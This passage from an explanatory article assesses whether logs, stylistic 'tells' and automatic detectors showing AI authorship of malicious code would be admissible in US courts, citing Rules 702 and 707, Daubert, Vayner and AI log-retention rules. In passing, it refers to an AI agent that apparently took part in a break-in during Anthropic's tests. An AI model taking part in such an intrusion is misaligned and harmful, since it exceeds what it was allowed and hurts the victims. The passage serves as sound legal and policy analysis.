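The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months. Even if that rule had applied to Anthropic's tests, keeping logs for only six months would have preserved the record of the tip but not of the break-in. The rule doesn't cover most chatbots and coding agents, and some providers offer business customers contracts under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers.

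*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident reports omit sensitive information that can help explain what went wrong, such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. The same information can expose an innocent customer's private life or business plans. A reasonable compromise would be to keep each call's time, account and digital fingerprint for years, and its full text for a shorter period. The fingerprint can later confirm that a recovered transcript is genuine if it matches the original exactly, but it can't help a provider search for behaviour that nobody has reported.

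### What a court would require

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not would help the court, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges may also consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use and whether other experts accept it.

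Testimony based on tells would be weak on error rate, because no published study has measured it. If an analyst testified that a script's docstrings and severity score show that a model wrote it, a defence lawyer would ask how often that analyst had said the same about human-written scripts. In 2016, a group of scientists advising the US president concluded that forensic methods that depend on an examiner's judgement need to have their error rates measured by testing many examiners on samples of known origin.

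A judge might still admit the testimony, since courts have accepted other forensic methods with poorly measured error rates. A judge would be more likely to admit a modest claim, such as that the features are common in a certain model's output, than one that uses Huntress's word "undeniably". Even a perfect method would prove only authorship, which may not matter much to the case, because someone who steals a database has stolen it whether or not a chatbot wrote the script.

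Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion would fall under Rule 702 coming from a human expert. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published it in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. It is not in force, and under the usual timetable for new rules it could not take effect before December 2027.

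Rule 707 would matter most for automatic detectors. A prosecutor would have to show that a detector was reliable on the kind of code in question before giving the jury its estimate of, say, a 98% probability of AI authorship. The rule could also affect a provider that used a model to decide which of its transcripts showed wrongdoing and offered the model's classifications as evidence. The transcripts themselves would raise fewer problems, because people could read them. The rule would change little for an analyst who testifies in person, because Rule 702 already applies.

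Logs are easier to get admitted as evidence in court than tells. A company's routine records can qualify for an exception to the ban on hearsay, and a qualified person can certify in writing that an electronic system produced them accurately. The other side can still argue that the logs are incomplete or altered.

Linking an account to a person is the harder step. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), a federal appeals court threw out a conviction because prosecutors had relied on a social media profile in the defendant's name without enough evidence that he had created it or was responsible for it. The same objection would apply to a wiki post signed "OpenAIResearcher" if there were no other evidence, or to a provider's record that led only to Dunmore's account.

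Investigators can use tells much earlier in a case, under a lower standard. A US judge can issue a search warrant on probable cause, and most of the rules of evidence do not apply to the application. A leftover citation marker, together with other evidence of a crime, might therefore help persuade a judge to order a chatbot company to hand over its records. If the company is abroad, investigators may need help from that country's government, and the company may delete the records before that help arrives.
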